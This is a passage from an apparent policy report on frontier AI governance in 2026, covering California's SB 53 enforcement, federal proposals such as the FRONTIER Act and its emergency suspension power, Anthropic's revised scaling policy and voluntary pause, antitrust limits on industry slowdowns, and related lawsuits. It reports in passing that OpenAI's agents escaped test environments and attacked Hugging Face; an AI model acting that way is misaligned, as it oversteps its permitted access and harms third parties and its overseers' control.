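The Carnegie study is sympathetic to SB 53. Its thirteen writers include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the expert group whose report inspired the law and has since moved to Anthropic. They see the law as a way out of a dilemma in which legislators may entrench bad rules if they act before they understand the dangers, but may leave society exposed if they wait for better evidence. They expect the companies' disclosures under SB 53, and the government's checks on them, to supply that evidence.

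Ziosi and colleagues write that some basic questions about implementing the law remain open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information. They expect California's early answers to shape its approach for years. The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why the level of detail matters, because a precise framework would have left less room to argue about which safeguards OpenAI owed.

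They also want California to strengthen outside evaluation, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Their proposals cover much of what the legislature removed from SB 53 in September 2025, including audits and the duty to report when a model first reached a danger threshold set by its developer. Under that duty, OpenAI might have had to notify the state when it found that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. The company announced the finding and paused some internal work on the model until it had better security, but it decided for itself what to disclose.

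In the first year, California had little ability to verify what companies told it. The state could receive confidential risk summaries and read what companies published, but it had no auditor to inspect them. When Bonta wanted to know how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents, he needed an investigation and subpoenas, and he says the company still withheld most of the details. An attorney general can do this for one company after a notorious incident, but not easily for every developer every quarter, especially with the eight staff his department had estimated it would need for SB 53.

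Officials did act quickly once an incident was public and had an identifiable victim, which is evidence that California is willing to confront a frontier developer, even one of the most valuable companies in the state. They are not known to have acted on the Midas Project's allegations, which concern missing entries in a document and involve no injured party. The attorney general's office may be investigating privately, may disagree with the group's reading of the framework, or may prefer a case in which a judge can order changes. But SB 53 consists mainly of duties to write, publish and report, so enforcing it depends on officials pursuing failures that have not yet hurt anyone.

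SB 53 may also help prosecutors in cases that do not cite it. Companies must publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, and if a company ignores a detailed safety policy it has published, the state can use the policy as evidence for a claim of deception. Disclosure is therefore more useful than SB 53's fines suggest, but it also gives lawyers another reason to advise companies to promise less.

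The first official summary of incident reports is due in 2027. Under the state's reading of the threshold, even the attack on Hugging Face did not have to be reported, so a summary with few or no reports for 2026 would not necessarily mean that companies broke the law.

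## Congress and the White House in 2026

While California was learning how to enforce SB 53, members of Congress drafted the first detailed federal rules for frontier developers, but none had become law by early December 2026. No federal statute required a developer to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor or report an incident, and Congress had given no official an express power to stop a dangerous model. Congress had not preempted the state laws, so SB 53 stayed in force and the New York and Illinois laws were still due to take effect in 2027.

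Unlike the 2025 moratorium, most of the year's proposals would place federal duties on developers and, in exchange, stop states from imposing similar ones.

### What the White House published

Trump's December 2025 order told two advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress, which the White House published on March 20, 2026, as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, and said states should not regulate the development of models. It also advised against creating a new federal body to regulate AI. On frontier models, it asked for little more than that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand what the models can do. The framework would have removed states' frontier laws without placing any binding duty on developers to address catastrophic risk.

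At the start of June, Trump signed an order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. The order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and ruled out licensing. It relied on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, but Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* points out that only Congress could fund that work. The White House and leading companies also agreed to a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier AI.

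A developer can decline a voluntary review without breaking the law. Biden's order had required companies to answer questions about their models, so in this respect the federal government had less power over frontier developers in 2026 than in early 2024.

### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. Two more members from each party joined them. The first title was about frontier models. The draft also dealt with jobs, education and research.

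DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft borrowed heavily from the state frontier laws. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. The maximum fine would be $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 allows $1 million per violation.

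The draft's main addition to the California and New York model was auditing. Each large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by CAISI. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the auditor would check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires either check. Trahan's office (2026) argued that private organizations are more agile than a federal regulator.

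Private auditors need a reason to be strict with the companies that pay them. The draft weakened one reason, the risk of being sued, by making auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Their main remaining reason would have been the threat of losing their license. Auditors would also have had to tell the attorney general about any imminent catastrophic risk. Federal and state attorneys general could have asked a court to enforce the draft's duties, but the draft created no emergency power to halt a model whose developer had met all of them.

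In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people used the models, and general laws would still apply. Trahan's office said California would lose its rule on disclosing training data, and that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call found no difference in the draft between federalizing a law and preempting it.

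The federal duties on frameworks and audits would have expired after three years too. Congress would then have had to renew the arrangement or leave the subject to the states. The expiration made the trade easier to reverse but gave developers little reason to build lasting compliance programs around the federal rules.

Safety groups objected to the draft's preemption of state law. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it did too little to justify displacing state law. Industry and labor groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

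### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced as H.R. 9925 on July 23. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
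- A company would also need a framework, a yearly compliance audit and federal registration if, over the past three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion developing AI.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending, a company would also need a licensed auditor to judge whether its precautions were adequate, at least every six months.

The spending test would cover some developers that spend heavily but whose revenue is too small for the main duties in California and New York. But a company has to meet both tests to leave the lightest tier, so a start-up with billions in funding and no product to sell would stay there. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even if developers learned to build dangerous models more cheaply.

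The bill is much stricter about incidents than the state laws are. Loss of control of a model and unauthorized access to its weights both count as critical safety incidents, whether or not anyone is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. Under the bill, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face within three days. California said the attack fell below the threshold in SB 53.

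Companies would also have less freedom over what they promise in their frameworks. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would set minimum requirements. The bill lets this official decide how strict to be, so the federal minimum could rule out the empty frameworks that SB 53 allows or be nearly as lax as SB 53.

The largest developers would have to meet a standard that their own documents do not set. The auditor would judge whether a company achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a developer expected a model to produce $500 billion in benefits and saw a 10 per cent chance of a disaster costing $2 trillion. Counted only in money, the expected loss is $200 billion, so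 the model would pass. Yet few people would accept a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster, especially if they bore the risk while others profited.

A company that received a bad assessment would have 14 days to tell the auditor what it planned to do, and the auditor would have a week to say whether the plan was good enough. The bill does not expressly require the company to carry out the auditor's recommendations, although the Commerce Department's rules might add that requirement.

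Violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general who signed up to receive the reports could sue for these fines and for court orders. Unlike Biden's order, the duties could therefore survive a federal administration that did not want to enforce them. However, a federal suit would put a state's suit over the same violations on hold, so even a weak federal case could delay state enforcement.

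The new office might struggle to do any of this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another forum post, faults the bill for including no appropriation and no special hiring powers. The June draft had authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. The bill also dropped the draft's whistleblower protections, which would have covered contractors and given employees who suffered retaliation double their lost pay. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes that omission.

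### The emergency power

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. The Secretary could therefore argue that the risk is present, and justifies acting, long before a disaster is near. A developer would answer that "imminent" must mean more than that, and a court would have to decide.

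The Secretary would need only a preliminary determination to issue a provisional order. The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both if the danger left no time. The order would last at most 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide and would have to show adequate evidence. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on fresh findings.

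No court could review the order until it became final, except on constitutional claims. The company could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, where a judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A company that disobeyed would owe up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for ten years.

These powers reach further than SB 1047 in that they cover training and evaluation, which SB 1047's ban exempted. OpenAI was evaluating its models when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Under section 8, the Secretary could have suspended those tests after finding that the models posed a present risk of a much worse cyberattack.

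The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised threats by the White House, but the only federal official able to stop a dangerous model would be a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss. Gadinis wants to avoid this kind of political control.

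An emergency order would bind one developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly helping it evade the order. By default, it would also cover any later model trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. If the Secretary suspended Company A's model, Company B could continue with its own unless the Secretary found the same danger in it, so an order would not by itself slow a race between developers.

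### Which state laws the bill would displace

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. The ban has no end date, unlike the draft's three-year ban. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the targets. Whether the bill would block these laws is less certain than the sponsors suggest, because a state could argue that a law already in force imposes nothing "new."

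If the sponsors are right, the bill would also leave a gap between state and federal requirements. It does not delay preemption, so state framework duties would end when the president signed it, but developers would have a year to publish a federal framework.

Although the bill would displace the kind of law that states have managed to enact, it would leave more to the states than its critics might expect. General laws, including those that Bonta used to sue OpenAI, would survive, as would laws protecting children. The three areas do not include whistleblower protection or, read literally, the question of whether a model is safe enough to release. California could therefore still pass something like SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, the kind of law that governors have rejected.

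### Other proposals, from July to November

On the day Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, were promoting the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm.

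In September, Reuters reported that Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI bill. According to Stan's account of that report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws.

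This was the closest any Republican leader had come to the provisions of SB 1047. The public also knew less about this proposal than about any other, because the negotiators had published no text and Reuters relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and one other person. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz described the subject more narrowly, as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which might leave out loss of control.

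Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the same month. It would outlaw AI more capable than people as well as systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban would depend on what a system could do, so officials would not have to show that a particular model was about to cause a disaster. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the ban would cover existing systems.

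On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill's evaluators would need no license, and that the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. In an emergency, a company could therefore keep running a model while the government assembled its case. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and the court reviews the decision later. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main one before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

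Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties for violations, and give the government emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave states free to adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

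| Proposal | Main duties | Who could stop a model, and on what showing | State law | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 4 | Frameworks, licensed auditors, incident reports within 15 days | No emergency power; courts could enforce the draft's duties | Three-year bar on laws aimed at model development | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 23 | Frameworks that meet federal minimums, audits, incident reports within 72 hours | Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Permanent bar on new duties in three areas | Referred to committee; Trahan summarized an update on November 19 |
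| AI Kill Switch Act, July 23 | Ability to slow, suspend or shut down models | Homeland Security, if a system could cause catastrophic harm | No preemption reported | Introduced |
| Senate draft, reported in September | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | The government, if it judged a model unsafe; company could sue | Overrides state AI laws | Under negotiation |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Pause in advanced development | Banned outright if superintelligent or showing listed traits | No preemption reported | Introduced |
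| Anthropic's bill, published October 16 | Evaluation by outsiders who need no license | The government, after proving imminent catastrophic risk to a court | Overrides some state laws | Private proposal, due for revision |
| SAFE AI Act, November 19 | Frameworks, incident reports, outside checks | Emergency federal authority, for serious and immediate danger | States may go further | Outline |

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, to require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. By the end of 2026, support for giving the federal government the power to stop a model had spread from a few senators to the Senate's Republican leadership.

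### What moved opinion during the year

The summer's incidents are the obvious explanation, and sponsors cited them. Lieu and Moran acted two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Jacobs argued in November that an industry whose models escape from tests and attack other firms should not police itself, and Beyer said recent incidents showed how urgent the task was.

The process began before the incidents, as Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft in June. The attack probably had little influence even on the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, because section 8 runs to about sixteen pages and the text is dated July 22, one day after OpenAI's announcement. The attack more likely helped bills that members had already drafted, by giving them a real example to cite. In a press statement archived by Capitol Releases, the bill's backers warned that Congress must act "before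 the next major incident" and announced the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group.

Companies had also begun asking for federal rules before the summer. OpenAI published a blueprint on June 2, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the blueprint's central idea as "reverse federalism", in which Congress writes recent and pending state laws into federal law. The federal evaluator OpenAI proposed could not block a release, while Anthropic's bill would have allowed a block only through a court. Both companies accepted duties to disclose and undergo testing more readily than a regulator that could stop a model on its own authority.

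These requests made it harder for members to claim that regulation would ruin the industry, but the companies also had something to gain. A federal version of state law would cost little for a company already complying with California's, and preemption would protect it from stricter state laws later. Investors behind Leading the Future also wanted a national framework, while spending heavily against the sponsor of the RAISE Act.

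The 26 state attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September wanted comprehensive federal regulation, so not all state officials were defending state law for its own sake. Both versions of the Obernolte-Trahan plan offered state attorneys general a share of enforcement, which gave them less reason to resist, but offered nothing to state legislators who wanted to write stricter laws.

Opponents of regulation had different fears. The White House had ruled out licensing and did not want a new rulemaking body, but the FRONTIER Act creates a new Under Secretary with power to make rules. The act licenses developers' auditors, though not the developers themselves. It also bars large developers from operating without registering and lets the government suspend a model. Congressman Jay Obernolte responded to such worries in a statement from his office, stressing that the bill focuses on the largest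 developers and gives them "clear rules of the road".

The Senate acted more readily on harms with an identifiable victim. In January it passed a bill letting people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Neither chamber is known to have voted on a frontier bill in 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Cruz canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

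### Federal duties in exchange for preemption

The trade follows the logic Thomas set out, in which each side needs the other's votes. Each version also improved on the last from the safety groups' point of view. The moratorium had offered them nothing, the June draft added audits, and the July bill added an emergency power and narrower preemption.

The bill's preemption of state laws needs no staff, money or regulations, so a developer could cite it in court as soon as the bill became law. The federal duties, however, need an Under Secretary, several sets of rules, a market of licensed auditors and a government willing to enforce them. If the administration filled the office slowly or wrote lax requirements, the states would have given up their laws and received little in return. State attorneys general could sue over the duties in the statute, but they could not write the missing rules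 or issue an emergency order.

Americans for Responsible Innovation sought a better exchange, in which it would accept narrow preemption on certain conditions. It wants the government to test and audit developers itself until a healthy market of private auditors exists. In its view, "No arrangement of private assurers can ever substitute" for the government's authority to act. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act meets part of this demand, but the act relies on private auditors from the start. Another remedy, which would be simple to draft, would be to delay preemption until the federal duties apply.

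The SAFE AI Act outline would set a federal minimum without preempting stricter state laws, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act would stand even if the federal rule were weak or unenforced. Maloy's support suggests that this approach can appeal to some Republicans, since she wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards. Several Republican senators opposed the moratorium in 2025 for similar reasons.

If the federal law were only a floor, companies would lose their main reason to help pass it, because they would have to obey it and still face stricter rules in any state that wanted them. Congress could partly make up for this by letting companies file one report that satisfies every government, as New York's law already allows. But developers value avoiding duplicate paperwork less than a guarantee against another SB 1047, which a floor would not give them.

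### What changes in January 2027

All pending bills die when the current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, choose the committee chairs, and decide which bills get hearings and votes. Thune and Cruz will lose the posts that made their negotiations important. A bill without preemption will have a better chance of reaching the floor than it had in 2026.

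Democrats still cannot enact a binding frontier AI law alone. The Senate's 60-vote rule will apply, and Trump, whose administration asked for preemption and rejected licensing, can veto whatever passes. The new majority will find it easier to reject a bad deal than to pass a law without accepting one.

Some Democrats want to go well beyond disclosure and audits. In November Casar said that banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. This ban would be narrower than the one on superintelligence but would still prohibit work that frontier developers are pursuing. Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) reports that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again urged a pause. Neither the ban on self-improvement nor the pause has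 an evident path to 60 Senate votes or to Trump's signature.

Even if Congress acted quickly, protections would take time to apply. If it enacted the July text of the FRONTIER Act in June 2027, large developers would not have to publish their frameworks until June 2028. The largest would not need an outside auditor to judge whether their frameworks were adequate until a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first auditor able to do so. The Secretary of Commerce could use the emergency power immediately but would not have to.

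## Restraints on developers that did not come from new American law

On a few occasions between 2023 and 2026, frontier developers held back when no law required them to, which suggests that binding law is not the only thing that can constrain them. Governments also restrained them under laws written without AI in mind, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's own AI law against American companies.

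### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to add stricter safeguards as its models reached set capability levels, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and not to train or deploy a model without those safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause.

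Anthropic replaced the policy on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version says the company had previously committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

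Anthropic still makes two promises to delay models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, and both depend on competitors. It will hold such a model back if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also wait if all its competitors at that level can show that their models are under control and Anthropic cannot yet match their precautions. Neither promise would require Akash Wasil's Company A, which has a careless rival two months behind, to wait. Anthropic wrote that no developer had yet paused for safety while less careful rivals moved ahead, but that this looked likely enough to prepare for.

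Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, tests of dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous, and by the time a long laboratory trial ended, more powerful models were already available. Second, some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Third, it cited an "anti-regulatory political climate". Anthropic had hoped that its policy would prompt governments to act as models became more dangerous, but federal discussion of safety had made little progress. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

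Competition was only part of the explanation. The employee who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders were unpersuaded and thought the company had broken its commitments.

The revision strongly supports the necessity claim, because a company founded on concern about safety gave up its most demanding promise, largely for the predicted reason. The revision also suggests that failing to pass laws can weaken voluntary restraint, since Anthropic had designed its promise assuming that governments would eventually take over the hardest part.

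Anthropic's old policy had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version. Anthropic could afford those filters, and it withdrew the promise before keeping it became very expensive.

SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks and did not prevent the change. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so California's attorney general may never have been able to enforce the pledge to pause. Even if the pledge had been in that framework, SB 53 would have let Anthropic remove it as long as the company published a justification. Anthropic kept revising the policy. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the April revision clarified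 that the company could pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on July 8.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic used that freedom in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the paragraph reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

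Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and temporarily limited its staff's use of one model. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that three outside organizations, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, now have evaluators inside the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

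These steps had a competitive downside. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. One morning's trading is only weak evidence against the premise that investors punish caution. Rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had also circulated that weekend and may have affected the price.

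The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the six-week delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure is low mainly because Anthropic continued its research and could keep improving its methods while the large training run waited. The estimate depends on an uncertain model of AI progress. It also measures only time, and six weeks of security work could make the next model harder to steal even if the model arrived almost as soon.

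Amodei's proposals for legislation give a rough idea of what he thinks a company cannot do alone. He wants developers to have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout AI's takeover of AI research, the full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, in force from January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, would delay it by about two months.

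The November delay weakens the word "only", because a leading company gave up some of its lead without being legally required to. By late September, OpenAI had also paused training for the second time, according to Fortune, but it did so after its agents had again escaped a test environment. A company that restrains itself voluntarily decides how long the restraint lasts and can end it whenever a rival gets close. Amodei does not rely on voluntary restraint. He wants the government to be able to block both the release and the internal training of models that pose an unacceptable risk.

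### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Companies could escape the race without a regulator by all agreeing to slow down. This would be legally risky because American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to release better products more slowly could violate that law, and a plaintiff who proves a violation can recover three times the damage it caused them.

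On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They say the companies agreed to progress more slowly than competition would have required, which would make the subscriptions worth less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also rely on a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

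The plaintiffs are challenging an alleged private agreement between companies to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, as Anthropic did in November, and they accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They may struggle to prove that an agreement exists, because courts require more than evidence that competitors behaved alike, and endorsing a rival's essay is not obviously a commitment to do anything.

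If the companies did agree, safety might be a poor antitrust defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. A narrower agreement on shared testing standards would be easier to defend than one on the speed of development.

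Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. In Congress, Republican Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. There is reason for suspicion because, as Karpf points out, Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. An agreed slowdown could protect Anthropic's lead as well as the public.

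The president may be able to act without Congress under the Defense Production Act, on which Biden based his reporting requirement. The act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for the national defense, and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. Officials used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. It is doubtful that it could cover an agreement to slow a technology down, and Trump has rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

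Antitrust law obstructs the most obvious private alternative to regulation, an agreement among rivals to slow down. This strengthens the case that companies need the government's help, but it doesn't establish that they need binding rules. A law could allow such agreements without imposing a duty on anyone, though each company would still be free to refuse or withdraw.

### The order that took two models offline

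In June 2026 the Trump administration directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline to comply (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing its national security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

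Export law can reach domestic users because it treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A company that cannot check every chatbot user's nationality may find it simplest to switch the model off. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging federal agencies in court, so a company has little protection against a mistaken order.

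The directive took a frontier model away from its users, which no state frontier law can do. It therefore supports the idea that external law can bind developers when their own promises might not, and it shows that such law need not be a new statute about AI. But it was a poor substitute for such a statute, because its purpose was to keep foreigners from using the models, and Anthropic's competitors could continue selling theirs. An administration that wanted faster development could also choose not to use the power, however dangerous a model was.

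### Liability and the nonprofits' lawsuit

Ordinary liability law already requires developers to take reasonable care. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue claims against Character.AI under existing law, on the theory that its chatbot app, which her teenage son had used before his suicide, was a defective product. SB 1047 would have applied the reasonable care standard before release. Under ordinary liability law, a victim normally has to suffer harm first and then prove that the developer caused it.

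Amodei wants to keep this liability in full and says that complying with an AI statute should not protect a company from it. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also says that liability is not enough and asks for both liability and a statute, "not either alone". Mowshowitz agrees that the incentives from liability alone "do not line up". A company racing for an enormous market may accept the risk of a lawsuit.

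Some older laws let courts act before a disaster. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing more advanced models. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, the consumer statute that Attorney General Bonta invoked against OpenAI four days later. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

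Private plaintiffs can seek court orders under this law but cannot collect civil penalties. They must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In 2023 California's Supreme Court made this easier for organizations by ruling that staff time diverted to counter the practice can count as such a loss. Public nuisance claims are harder for private plaintiffs, who must show a special injury that the general public does not share.

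Orders under the Unfair Competition Law can change how a very large company behaves. In 2021 a federal judge used the law to make Apple let app developers tell customers about cheaper ways to pay. But that order concerned one clause in Apple's rules, while the nonprofits want a judge to halt an industry's main line of research. California judges can decline such cases when deciding them would mean settling complicated questions of economic policy, and the companies will presumably argue that a legislature should decide this one.

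The nonprofits' suit has one advantage over the attorney general's. It names five leading developers, so an order would restrain all five and none of them would lose ground to another. No judge has ordered the companies to do anything, so the suit so far shows only that external law includes more than new legislation. It may also give executives another reason to stop warning about catastrophic risk.

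### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer of such a model must test and secure it, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce the risks, whereas SB 53 contains no general duty to reduce a risk.

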